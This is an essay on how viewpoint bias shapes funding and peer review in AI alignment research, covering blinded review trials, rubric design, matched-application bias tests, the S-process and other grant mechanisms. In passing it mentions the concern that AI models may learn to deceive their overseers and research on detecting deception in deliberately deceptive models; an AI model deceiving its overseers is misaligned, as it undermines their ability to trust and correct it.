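Political opinions rarely determine whether an experiment is sound. Disputes between schools of economics are closer to those in alignment than political disputes are, because they concern how the subject works. Heterodox economists, such as Marxists and some followers of Keynes, reject basic parts of the mainstream theory, in which markets consist of people and firms pursuing their own goals as well as they can.

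Since 1986, panels of academics have periodically graded the research of British university departments, and the grades help decide how much public money each university gets. The heterodox economist Frederic Lee argued that this had narrowed economics. In his account, the economics panels consisted mostly of mainstream economists, who valued mainstream journals. Departments that wanted high grades therefore hired people who published in those journals, and the most successful departments supplied members for later panels. This is nearly the loop that Akerlof and Michaillat describe, except that departments would be responding to how they expected the panel to judge, even if its members read every paper fairly.

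Defenders reply that panels judge each piece of work on its merits, and the rules for the 2014 exercise forbade them to use journal rankings. If mainstream economics is better, the panels were right to rate it higher. Universities can also submit heterodox economists' work to other panels, such as the one for business and management, so some of those who left economics departments may have kept doing the same research elsewhere. The mainstream also dominates in the United States, which has no such national exercise, and this suggests that the British exercise may have sped up a change that was already happening.

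It is hard to choose between these accounts without a measure of quality that both schools accept. Alignment funders have the same difficulty. If they stopped funding agent foundations and its researchers moved to mathematics departments, the funders and researchers could disagree about whether the field had dropped a weak agenda or lost a good one.

### How separate the communities in AI safety are

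The most detailed measurements of separation between fields near alignment concern AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination by algorithms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified each by its keywords as safety, ethics or a mixture. They then analyzed co-authorship rather than citations, so the results show who works together but not who reads whom.

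Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within the same group, safety or ethics. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so chance doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

Some of the other results are weaker than they first appear. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from a few people writing with a great many others. Ethics researchers were slightly harder to connect with one another (15.0% within five steps) than with safety researchers. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% had used keywords from both sides.

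Roytburg and Miller also define safety much more broadly than alignment, with keywords such as "explainability", "jailbreaking" and "testing". An interpretability researcher and a theorist would both count as safety researchers, so the study can't show how far apart they are. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the theoretical work appears.

Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement of the camps within alignment. A fellowship programme could start with its own records, noting each mentor's agenda, each fellow's agenda before and after the programme, and which fellows later became mentors. If theorists make up 20% of good applicants but 5% of later mentors, the programme may be narrowing the field. It would then have to find out whether the missing theorists were rejected, changed their minds or left for other reasons.

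### How far the comparison with alignment holds

In some ways alignment resembles a low-power science. Results seldom show which agenda is right, and experienced researchers in TASTE barely agreed about similar proposals. If evaluators can hardly tell whether good work rests on a correct or a mistaken worldview, the model predicts that the majority view will win, whether or not it is true. Theory was the least popular approach in Berg and colleagues' poll, so under this model theorists would lose even if they were right.

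Unlike political views in psychology, views about alignment are partly technical claims. Whether psychologists vote Republican has little to do with most of their experiments, so evaluators have no excuse for penalising it. But an alignment researcher's belief that models will learn to deceive their overseers may determine whether a project makes sense, so evaluators can reasonably take it into account. It would be foolish to give every belief an equal share of the places.

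Alignment is also growing much faster than economics or psychology, and many of its new members come from other fields. The model leaves this out, because every candidate in it learns a paradigm from a senior scientist in the field. Suppose 30 of 100 senior researchers hold the correct view, and evaluators are as biased as in the first row of the earlier table. If 200 outsiders apply and half hold the correct view, evaluators accept 46 of those and about 49 of the others. The correct view's share rises to 39%, above the 37% it needs to win. If only 40 of the 200 hold it, perhaps because the rest have read what funders like, the share falls to 25%.

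So growth could preserve a minority view or eliminate it sooner, depending on where the newcomers come from. Growth also makes early decisions more important, because in a field that doubles every few years, most evaluators will soon be people whom today's evaluators chose.

The most hopeful difference is that alignment researchers get evidence from new AI models every few months, whereas geocentric astronomers had to wait decades for better instruments. Some researchers have already changed their minds, including Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple on how dangerous AI is. In the model, a modest rise in power can turn a losing paradigm into a winning one. New evidence should make some disputes easier to settle, such as whether interpretability tools can find deception in models that researchers have trained to deceive, but it may not help with disputes about systems far more capable than people.

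More evidence also helps only if evaluators use it when they choose people. A mentor who picks fellows for their skill with the mentor's own methods may keep doing so after a new result has undermined those methods. Surgeons similarly went on training others to perform radical mastectomies after George Crile published figures in 1961 showing that this disfiguring operation for breast cancer saved no more lives than simpler surgery. In 1968, radical mastectomies still made up 86% of breast cancer operations.

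Finally, two alignment agendas can both be useful, whereas in the model one paradigm is better and progress means everyone adopting it. If interpretability has a 70% chance of helping and theory a 20% chance, a funder may still want some people working on theory in case interpretability fails. Losing the theorists would then do harm even though the majority had chosen the more promising agenda, since training replacements could take years.

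## Changing what reviewers see and what they are asked

A single funder or fellowship can do little about the slow loss of viewpoints across a whole field, but it decides what its reviewers read, which questions they answer and whether they talk to one another before scoring. It can also test how biased its reviewers are, although a reliable test takes more reviewers than most alignment organisations have.

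### Hiding applicants' names

A reviewer who doesn't know the applicant's name can't easily reward a friend, a famous supervisor or a degree from a prestigious university. The NSF tried anonymous review in the Big Pitch. Applicants sent in the standard 15-page proposal and a two-page synopsis of the central idea that left out names and affiliations. One panel rated the full proposals and another rated the synopses, and they picked largely different projects.

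*NSF's 'Big Pitch' Tests Anonymized Grant Reviews* (2012), a report in *Science*, suggested that bias might be causing the NSF to turn down deserving proposals. One Big Pitch winner, the microbiologist Shirley Taylor, had twice failed to get NIH money. She said reviewers had doubted her preliminary results because she had few publications, and that anonymity let reviewers focus on the novelty of the science.

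The trial can't show whether she was right. The physicist Ted Bunn objects in *Does NSF know how to design an experiment?* that the NSF changed the length and the anonymity together, so either could have produced the different choices. *Big Pitch or Big Lottery?* (Yarkoni, 2012) adds that two pages may be too little to judge, in which case the second panel was choosing almost at random. Giving the synopses to two separate panels would have tested this. The NSF planned another round to separate the effects of length and anonymity, but the first rounds produced only about 25 awards.

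Panels normally disagree somewhat even when they read the same thing. Forscher and colleagues found a reliability of 0.2 for three NIH reviewers. If two panels' scores correlate at that level and each panel funds its top fifth, each will fund only about 28% of the other's choices.

The NIH later paid for a much larger trial. A contractor removed names and institutions from 1,200 real applications, 400 from Black scientists and 800 from white scientists, and recruited six reviewers for each, three to read the original and three to read the edited version. White applicants scored better in both formats. Among applications matched for earlier scores and career stage, hiding identities cut the gap from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, because white applicants scored worse while Black applicants' scores didn't change. The planned test of this effect was not statistically significant, but a second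 comparison, with randomly chosen white applicants, was.

Reviewers may have been giving established scientists credit for their reputations. But the editing may also have removed information that applicants relied on, such as a well-known name used in place of a description of a method. In that case, the effect would fade once applicants learned to write for anonymous review.

The Beckman Foundation, which funds young chemists and life scientists, began requiring applicants to anonymise their opening letters. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren, Patras and Hicks, 2024) compares the four years before this change with the four years after. Applicants from the ten most prestigious institutions were 1.6 times as likely as the average applicant to be invited to the next stage before the change, and 1.2 times as likely afterwards. Part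 of the drop occurred because the foundation also began inviting 42% of applicants instead of 30%, which lowers the highest ratio possible. The odds ratio still fell, from about 2.1 to 1.4. The applicants and reviewers changed every year, so other causes are possible. The balance between men and women didn't shift.

Anonymity doesn't always remove a gap either. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) studied research proposals submitted to the Gates Foundation from 2008 to 2017. Reviewers didn't see applicants' names, but women still got significantly lower scores, and neither the topics nor the available measures of applicants' quality explained the gap. Reviewers must have been responding to something in the text of the proposals.

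### Why the agenda stays visible

Viewpoint bias also enters through the text of a proposal. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote applicant B's proposal still reads a plan to prove a theorem about corrigibility, and can still think such theorems are useless. Deleting the agenda would remove what the reviewer has to judge.

In a small field, a research agenda can also reveal whose it is. Reviewers in the NIH trial correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of their reviews of edited applications, although staff had spent 4 to 12 hours editing and checking each one. Agent foundations has far fewer researchers than biomedicine, so its specialists would probably recognise one another more often.

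An alignment organisation can still remove referees' names and any statements of belief that the project doesn't need, such as an applicant's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Hiding the CV at first may also make reviewers depend more on the proposal. In a Dutch Research Council competition for awards of €800,000, all the panellists saw CVs, but half saw full proposals and the other half saw one-paragraph summaries. The two groups' rankings didn't detectably differ, so the full proposals seem to have added little once panellists had the CVs.

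A funder could have reviewers score an anonymous proposal, then show them the CV and let them revise their scores. If it keeps both scores, it can see how much the CV changed them. Hultgren and colleagues cite a study of this kind of process in which reviewers were more likely to raise their scores at the second stage for experienced applicants from well-resourced institutions. Some of those increases may be justified, since experience helps people finish projects.

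### Fixing the criteria and weights in advance

An evaluator who chooses how to weight the criteria after reading the applications can justify almost any preference. Suppose applicant A's project scores 8 for tractability and 5 for importance, and applicant B's scores 4 and 9. With 60% of the weight on tractability, A wins by 6.8 to 6.0. With 60% on importance, B wins by 7.0 to 6.2. Fixing the weights beforehand stops an evaluator from changing them to suit a favourite.

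But fixed weights affect only how reviewers combine their marks, and the bias may already be in the marks. One analysis of NIH reviews found that reviewers' marks on separate criteria accounted for all of the gap in overall scores between Black and white applicants. Similarly, a reviewer who dislikes theory may give B's proof 2 for tractability instead of 4, and no choice of weights will correct that.

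Giving reviewers the same form doesn't guarantee agreement either. The NIH reviewers in Pier and colleagues' study all used the same criteria and nine-point scale but showed no agreement.

A rubric can also make a bias official. Two of the NIH's criteria are the investigator and the research environment, which direct reviewers to consider reputation and resources. An alignment rubric written by people who run experiments could do the same for their assumptions, as in these invented examples:

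| Question on the form | Assumption behind it | Fairer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiment will test the idea during the fellowship? | Useful work is testable on today's models | What could show the applicant, during the fellowship, that the idea is failing? |
| Which existing systems does the result cover? | Current systems are the ones that matter | Which systems does the result cover, and why those? |
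| How clearly does the applicant explain the risk of AI takeover? | Takeover is the reason to do alignment work | What problem would success help to solve? |

The organisation can test a draft rubric on old proposals. Theorists pick two strong and two weak theory proposals, experimentalists do the same for experimental proposals, and people from both camps use the rubric to score all eight. If the scores separate strong experimental proposals from weak ones but are equally low for all the theory proposals, the rubric needs rewriting.

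How reviewers apply even broad criteria depends on how those criteria are defined. The National Science Board (2025), which oversees the NSF, recommended keeping the agency's two review criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, but refining their definitions and seeking to rename the second "societal benefits".

### Scoring first and discussing afterwards

Reviewers who write down a score before they talk can't simply copy the expert closest to the topic. NIH reviewers already score alone first. They may then read the other critiques and revise, and they vote after the panel's discussion. In Pier and colleagues' study, discussion led reviewers on the same panel to agree but didn't lead different panels to agree with one another, so the funder should keep the first scores as well as the last.

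Averaging scores can hide a useful disagreement. In the Biophysical Society's *How can we better encourage funding of innovative research*, a member of NIH panels reports that discussions of exciting but risky applications often end without consensus. On the NIH's scale, where 1 is best, a proposal that half the panel scores 1 and half scores 5 gets the same average as one that everybody scores 3. The first may be a very good bet that depends on a disputed assumption, while the second is probably ordinary.

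The written record should give the reason for each large disagreement. If two reviewers gave B a low score because they thought the proof lacked a definition, and a third finds the definition on page four, the first two should raise their scores. If they gave the low score because they expect theory to arrive too late, the paper can't settle the disagreement, so they should record that expectation as a forecast and not let it affect the score for execution.

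This will fail when reviewers present a forecast as a technical flaw, perhaps without realising it. "The formal model is too idealised" could be a forecast or a technical objection. After a year or so, the organisation could count the objections by agenda. If reviewers complained of missing detail in 60% of theory proposals and 20% of experimental ones, theorists may be writing less detailed proposals, or reviewers may be filling in missing details only for experimentalists.

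Some funders skip discussion. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) describes the Villum Experiment, a grant scheme with anonymous, highly standardised applications whose reviewers don't deliberate. This prevents reviewers from deferring to one another but also leaves misreadings uncorrected. Researchers have done little work on whether review is better with or without discussion. *Our Bibliography of Peer Review Literature*, compiled by AIBS, an American biology organisation, files eight of its 369 articles under panel discussion.

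### Adding a reviewer from another school

Adding another reviewer's vote changes little. In the earlier example of a panel with four evaluators on A's side and one on B's, a sixth who shares B's worldview lowers A's average from 7.4 to 7.0 and raises B's from 5.6 to 6.0, so A still wins by a full point.

The outside reviewer is more useful as a source of information, like the historian in Lamont's study who explained a research strategy that his own field took for granted. The organisation could ask these questions:

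- Which apparent gaps would a specialist fill in without being told?
- Which flaws would worry people who accept the agenda?
- How does this compare with other work on the same agenda?
- What is the best argument that the problem matters, and which step would a sceptic reject?

A sceptical panel can use the answer to each question without changing its worldview. Answers to "Would you fund it?" mostly reflect which camp the reviewer belongs to.

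The panel should get an outside opinion on A's proposal too. Otherwise only B's proposal gets an extra reader, and Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower marks to proposals close to their own expertise.

A panel of experimentalists choosing an outside reviewer may pick a theorist who has given up on theory, because they find that theorist the most sensible. Theorists could nominate someone instead, though in a group that small the nominee may be B's supervisor or rival. A nominee with such a connection should declare it and, like an adviser, supply facts but not a score. No trial seems to have measured whether outside reviewers reduce viewpoint bias, so the case for them rests on interviews and argument.

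### Measuring bias with matched applications

An organisation can measure its reviewers' viewpoint bias directly by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's stated view on a contested question.

The project should be worth the same whichever view is right. For example, the applicant could propose software that checks whether published interpretability results replicate. In one version of the personal statement, the applicant says that alignment will probably be fairly easy, and in the other, that it will probably be very hard. The organisation assigns the versions to reviewers at random and asks for separate marks for execution quality and for the project overall. Some weeks earlier, it should ask the reviewers for their own views, among other routine questions.

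The useful comparison is between reviewers who agree with the version they read and reviewers who disagree with it. Comparing the two versions' average scores could miss the bias. If half the reviewers think alignment is easy, half think it is hard, and everyone adds a point to a version they agree with, the two versions will get the same average.

The changed sentence must not affect the merits of the project. If applicant A wrote that we can learn nothing about future models from experiments on current ones, a reviewer could fairly call A's proposal to run such experiments incoherent. The test therefore measures bias against a person's stated views, but not bias against an agenda such as agent foundations, because changing the agenda changes the work.

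To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the organisation needs this many reviewers in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.3, that is about 174 in each group, or 348 in all. If the top fifth of applicants get funding, a bias of 0.3 standard deviations against an applicant with a 20% chance would lower that chance to about 13%.

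Fewer reviewers are needed if each one rates one application they agree with and one they disagree with, because a harsh reviewer is then harsh on both. Reviewers would notice if they read the same application twice, so the organisation needs two different projects, and it swaps the statements between them for half of the reviewers. If a reviewer's two scores correlate at r, the formula becomes 2(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d². With r = 0.5, 87 reviewers are enough to detect d = 0.3.

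That correlation may be too high. Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3.1% of reviewers' disagreement to stable tendencies such as harshness, which suggests an r of about 0.03.

| Size of bias (standard deviations) | Separate reviewers, per group | Reviewers rating a pair, r = 0.5 | Reviewers rating a pair, r = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 196 | 381 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 87 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 31 | 61 |
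| 0.8 | 25 | 12 | 24 |

In a cheaper version, modelled on Mahoney's accident, the organisation puts the same small mistake in both applications and counts the reviewers who report it. If the gap were as large as Mahoney's, 71% against 25%, about 15 reviewers in each group would be enough. But small studies such as Mahoney's tend to exaggerate effects, and if the true figures were 48% and 25%, the test would need about 65 in each group.

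### Deception, consent and small organisations

Slipping invented applications into a real funding round would give the most realistic result, but it would use reviewers' time without their consent and could take a place from a real applicant. Reviewers who found out might stop trusting the organisation.

But reviewers who know what a test is for may hide their bias. Participants in the NIH trial gave informed consent and knew that it concerned anonymity, though they weren't told the racial mix of the applicants. After adjustment for other factors, applications got slightly better scores when reviewers guessed that the applicant was Black, and the researchers suspect that some reviewers were trying not to look prejudiced. A mentor who knows that a test concerns viewpoint bias will probably be careful too, so the test will understate the bias.

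A reasonable compromise is to ask reviewers, when they join, whether they accept that a few applications in the coming year will be tests, without saying which ones or what they test. The organisation pays for the extra time, keeps the tests out of the real ranking and explains everything afterwards. It should report results only for the group, because one reviewer's two scores are mostly noise. Reviewers who refuse may differ from those who accept, but getting consent seems worth that drawback.

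Most alignment organisations have far fewer than 87 reviewers. With 20 reviewers in each group, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations, so finding no difference would rule out only a very large bias. A small organisation shouldn't advertise such a result as evidence that it is fair.

An organisation could ask each reviewer to score more test applications. If each reviewer scored eight, four they agree with and four they disagree with, detecting a bias of 0.3 would take between 22 and 42 reviewers, depending on r. This assumes that all reviewers are about equally biased. Reviewers who read eight personal statements about how hard alignment is may also guess the purpose of the test. Nine organisations with ten reviewers each could also pool their results if they used the same applications and scale.

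Outside researchers can help with the design. Working with a grantmaker, Levine, Stein and Williams (2022) registered a randomised comparison of named and anonymous review in *Bias in Peer Review*. *The experimental research funders handbook*, from RoRI, an international alliance of funders and universities, explains how to run such trials. No alignment funder, fellowship or employer appears to have published a matched-application test. A large fellowship programme could probably run the first one most easily, by adding test applications to the practice set that new mentors score before a selection round.

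## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

Most funders start from the average when they turn reviewers' scores into a decision. Suppose four reviewers score applicant B's proof on a scale where 5 is best. Two theorists give it 5 and two experimentalists give it 1. Its average is 3.0, so it ranks below a project that all four find decent and score at 3.5.

Averaging the scores treats every point on the scale as worth the same. But research pays off unevenly, and a reviewer who gives one project a 5 and another a 3 may think the first is worth many times as much. If each extra point doubles a project's value, B's scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 correspond to values of 16, 16, 1 and 1, which average 8.5, while the rival's 3.5 corresponds to about 5.7. B should then win, even though nobody knows which pair of reviewers is right.

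### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, uses a different method called the S-process. The name is short for "simulation process", because software simulates what would happen if the funder left the decision to different people.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes a process in which each evaluator, or "recommender", gives every application a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they estimate the next dollar would do, given what the applicant has already received. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, allocating each one's money where that person's curves show the highest value. The next recommender starts from the new totals.

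Suppose one recommender trusts experiments, another trusts theory, and each can allocate $300,000 in steps of $100,000. Besides A's experiment and B's proof, there is an applicant C, who wants to build software that both camps could use. The recommenders value the first, second and third $100,000 for each applicant as follows:

| Applicant | Trusts experiments | Trusts theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
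| A | 10, 9, 6 | 4, 4, 3 | 7, 6.5, 4.5 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| C | 7, 6, 5 | 5, 5, 4 | 6, 5.5, 4.5 |

The algorithm then runs through six turns:

| Turn | Recommender | Where the $100,000 goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trusts experiments | A, worth 10 |
| 2 | Trusts theory | B, worth 8 |
| 3 | Trusts experiments | A again, worth 9 |
| 4 | Trusts theory | B again, worth 6 |
| 5 | Trusts experiments | C, worth 7, because a third step for A is worth only 6 |
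| 6 | Trusts theory | C again, worth 5, because a third step for B is worth only 4 |

Each applicant gets $200,000. If the recommenders had pooled the $600,000 and spent it by average value, A and C would have received $300,000 each and B nothing. B would have lost because the experimentalist's zeros halve its average. Harsher marking by the theorist wouldn't explain the loss, since both recommenders' figures add up to 43. In the S-process, those zeros affect only how the experimentalist spends their own share.

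The algorithm never compares one person's numbers with another's, so nobody gains influence by giving high numbers across the board. A recommender who expects others to fund C could still understate C's value and spend the money elsewhere. Recommenders discuss their curves and revise them during the round, which should make such understatement easier to spot.

Tallinn does the same for the recommenders, stating how much he values each additional dollar that each one gets to allocate. B gets money because a recommender with a budget believes in B, and the funder decides how large that budget is, so the S-process can fund B without settling who is right about theory.

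### Twelve recommenders in 2025

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the 2025 round had twelve recommenders in three tracks. Six worked in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track and three in a Fairness Track. Applicants could flag their work for either of the specialised tracks. In practice, recommenders often crossed track boundaries. The fund also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated thirteenth participant that used the average of everyone's curves. The round recommended $34.33 million in all:

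| Recommenders | People | Expected beforehand | Recommended | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean | – | – | $3.58M | – |

Each Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as each Fairness recommender. A panel can look balanced while one side controls very little of the money, so a funder who wants credit for diversity should publish the recommenders' names and the amounts they directed.

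The process is meant to favour projects that excite at least one recommender, and the published grants fit that aim. Of the 88 recommendations, 33 drew money from only one of the three tracks, and nine drew money from all three. The Synthetic Mean allocated its money differently, with 42% going to three organisations (FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism) and none to PIBBSS, a research group that got $1 million from the Freedom Track. Part of this contrast may come from the turn-taking, because an average recommender will see less value in the next dollar once somebody else has given a million.

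Researchers like B did fairly well. The Eisenstat Research Program, John Wentworth and the Agent Foundations Field Network, which all do theoretical work, received about $1.1 million in total. The Main and Freedom Tracks each funded all three, and the Fairness Track funded none of them. A theorist judged only by the Fairness recommenders would have concluded that the fund had no interest in theory.

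These figures describe who got money. Nobody has compared the later results of S-process grants with those of grants chosen by average score, and in alignment it would be hard to decide which results to compare.

### Lightcone Commons and the 2026 rounds

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept its three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. It expected to distribute $20–40 million across all of these and to announce its recommendations throughout the autumn.

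The process was under strain by then. One recommender, who has taken part four times, reported more than 200 applications in the latest round, even after the fund had filtered out those without an initial backer. Recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if divided evenly. The raters in TASTE, who agreed so little, had about as long for each item.

Lightcone Commons, the joint fund mentioned earlier, opens the same basic method to any large donor. Evaluators rank projects by funding priority, and donors rank evaluators by trust. When two evaluators want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the money they direct. Suppose one directs $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to get $100,000. The first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. If the second thinks the project should get $160,000, the second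 pays the remaining $60,000 alone.

Evaluators don't have to read every application or attend meetings, and can stick to what they know. This makes each application more likely to get an informed reader, but it also means that close reviewers, with the knowledge and preferences described earlier, make more of the decisions. An application that matches no evaluator's interests may not be read seriously.

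Donors' choice of evaluators matters even more at Lightcone Commons than at the SFF. Lightcone Commons advises donors who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours on evaluations, debates and the evaluators' other writing, partly to understand their worldviews. A donor who does this can easily pick the evaluator who agrees with them. Homophily then affects which evaluators are chosen, even though the evaluators' own choices look independent. Evaluators also receive 2% of the money they direct, which could add to the effect. An evaluator trusted with $2 million earns $40,000, and one with unpopular views earns less.

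By mid-November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the grants for its first round, in which it had expected to distribute $15–25 million. If the platform keeps each evaluator's funding order, those records could become more useful than the grant list, because a donor could check years later which evaluators ranked a successful project highly before anyone else did and which favoured projects that failed.

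### Golden tickets

A funder can keep ordinary scoring and protect contested proposals by giving each reviewer a golden ticket, which funds one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. Denmark's Villum Experiment does this. In *Catching Outliers*, Andrey Malenko and colleagues found that many venture capital firms similarly let a single enthusiastic partner approve a small early investment but want wider agreement for later ones. This is evidence of what experienced investors choose to do, but weaker evidence that their choices pay off.

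Golden tickets reduce the harm that averaging does to B if someone on the panel believes in B. They don't help a proposal that no reviewer strongly supports, and very novel proposals may be in that position if reviewers all penalise novelty. They also add favouritism. Rivera's evaluators named similarity as one of the strongest reasons to argue for a candidate, and a golden ticket lets a reviewer favour a similar candidate without persuading anyone. A funder can bar reviewers from using tickets on their students and co-authors, and ask them to write down their reasons. Favouritism towards a school of thought will remain, but here it does some good if every school has a ticket.

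### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, sometimes fund the few outstanding ones, and choose among the rest at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen some exploratory grants this way since 2013, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation later tried it. In a survey of New Zealand applicants, most respondents found the method acceptable for such grants.

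There is a strong case for choosing by lottery when reviewers can barely rank the remaining proposals. A lottery stops panels from spending hours on distinctions that another panel wouldn't reproduce, and it prevents small biases from tipping the final decision. But it also discards whatever the reviewers knew about which proposals were better.

A lottery removes only part of a viewpoint bias, because the bias still affects who gets into the lottery. In the earlier example, a bias of 0.3 standard deviations cut an applicant's chance from 20% to 13%. If reviewers instead pick the top 40% and choose half of them at random, the chance rises to about 14.5%, which recovers roughly a quarter of the loss. A larger pool would recover more, but would let in more weak proposals.

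Lotteries also give alignment funders a fair comparison that they currently lack. Applicants who won the draw differ from those who lost only by luck, so a funder can compare the two groups to learn, for example, whether a small grant keeps people in the field.

### Review by fellow applicants

In distributed peer review, applicants score one another's proposals. Astronomers proposed it for allocating telescope time, and the ALMA observatory in Chile now uses it for most proposals. The Research on Research Institute has worked with funders on trials, including one in which the Volkswagen Foundation had applicants and its usual panel judge the same proposals.

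Having applicants review each other reduces the power of a few established evaluators and supplies the many reviewers that a small field needs. It also gives applicants a reason to mark down rivals. Organisers usually limit this by not letting applicants review anyone they are competing against, or by averaging over enough reviewers that one hostile score has little effect.

When applicants review each other's proposals, a mostly one-sided pool of applicants makes a one-sided pool of reviewers. If 12% of applicants are theorists and each proposal goes to five random applicants, 53% of the theory proposals will have no theorist reviewing them. A funder can fix this by reserving one of the five places for someone who works on the same agenda as the proposal. It should also avoid copying the bonus that a 2013 NSF trial gave applicants for scoring close to the consensus. The bonus deters careless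 reviewing, but it also rewards dissenters for guessing what the majority thinks.

### Individual regrantors

A regranting programme gives individuals their own budgets and lets each decide alone which projects to fund. One regrantor, Joel Becker, supplied the whole $150,000 that an early-stage safety group in Sydney raised on Manifund. Four regrantors on the platform together gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure. An applicant like B needs to convince only one regrantor, and can try another if the first refuses.

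Regranting reduces the delay and compromise of committees and can reduce their shared errors, but it makes funding more dependent on whom the regrantor happens to know. Regrantors may also be less independent than they seem. Becker wrote that his view of the Sydney group was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Their influence may have improved his decision, but ten regrantors who consult the same colleagues have the correlated errors described earlier.

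### Separate budgets for worldviews

A funder can also set money aside for worldviews it doubts, instead of relying on a champion. Holden Karnofsky set out this policy for Open Philanthropy in 2016 as "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. He had larger differences in mind, such as how much weight to give animals or the distant future, but the reasoning applies to research agendas too. Part of the reasoning is that returns diminish, so the best projects in a neglected area may be worth more than the hundredth project in a favourite one.

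Suppose a funder thinks interpretability has a 70% chance of helping and theory has a 20% chance, and that value grows with the square root of the money spent on each, so four times the money buys twice the value. By the funder's own beliefs, the best split gives theory about 7.5% of the money. Giving theory 20% instead lowers the expected value by less than 2%. But if the funder has the two probabilities the wrong way round, the 20% split is worth 28% more than the 7.5% one. The funder can therefore guard against being wrong about the field's main dispute while giving up little expected value, though how much depends on how quickly returns diminish.

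Giving each worldview a separate budget reduces the error that a confident majority makes when it judges everything by one worldview. It also adds the risk of funding mediocre work because a budget has to be spent, which a funder can limit by carrying unspent money over to the next year. Somebody must also decide which worldviews are plausible enough to get a budget, and they will use their own worldview to decide.

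### When the most optimistic funder decides

Golden tickets, regranting and the S-process all let one supporter fund a project that others reject. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each act alone, whoever most overestimates the benefits will act, so the group does harmful things more often than a typical member would.

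Suppose a project would do harm, with a value of −1, and five funders each estimate its value with a typical error of 1. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A funder who backs anything that looks better than zero will back this project 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five backs it is 58%. Now suppose B's proof would do good, but four of the five funders distrust theory and each back it only 5% of the time, while the fifth backs it 85% of the time. Requiring more support protects against the harmful project and ruins B:

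| Support needed | Harmful project gets money | B's useful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | 88% |
| At least two | 18% | 16% |
| At least three | 3% | 1% |

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. Failing that, each can take into account that their decision matters only if the others have declined. In the example, if all five funders raised their bar from 0 to about 0.8, the harmful project would get money only 16% of the time, the same as with one funder. They also consider deferring to a group decision, such as a vote. As the table shows, voting on every grant would put minority views at a great disadvantage.

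A better rule would treat harm and lack of promise as different objections. One supporter could be enough to fund a project that nobody thinks is dangerous, even if most funders think it is useless. If a reviewer names a specific harm, such as speeding up dangerous capabilities, the project would need a second independent supporter or a group decision. Nobody is likely to call B's proof dangerous, so B keeps the 88%. The rule works less well where the camps disagree about what is harmful, as they do about work that makes models more reliable. Reviewers might also learn to call a project harmful when they just dislike it.

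The existing platforms do less than this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund marks a grant with an asterisk when a recommender publicly disowns it. In 2025, Zig Zag Technology's recommended grant of $30,000 got one asterisk, and Ovelle Bio's of $667,000 got two. Other donors can see this warning, but it doesn't stop the grant or include a reason. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators and donors cannot block one another's grants.

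### Recommenders from one community

All these methods depend on disagreement among the judges, who often come through the same network. Two of the named Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help run MIRI. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Commons, chooses its evaluators himself unless a donor brings one. People from one community can disagree sharply, as the 2025 grants to theorists suggest, but they may still share assumptions that none of them thinks to question.

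Suppose twelve recommenders each wrongly reject promising applicants half the time. As in the earlier example, they all follow one shared view in six cases out of ten and judge independently in the rest. All twelve then reject a promising applicant about 30% of the time. Replacing one of them with an outsider who is no more accurate but always judges independently cuts that rate to about 15%. An outsider helps much less when the funder averages scores, because the other eleven scores outweigh the outsider's.

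The outsider needs money of their own, however, and should probably be willing to take the funder's purpose seriously. Someone who thinks that AI can't cause a catastrophe has little basis for choosing between ways to prevent one. A statistician, a security engineer or a philosopher who accepts the aim but learned to do research elsewhere would be more useful. If funders ask their current evaluators for recommendations, they will mostly hear about friends, so they could instead look for people who have published good criticisms of the agendas that the funders already support.
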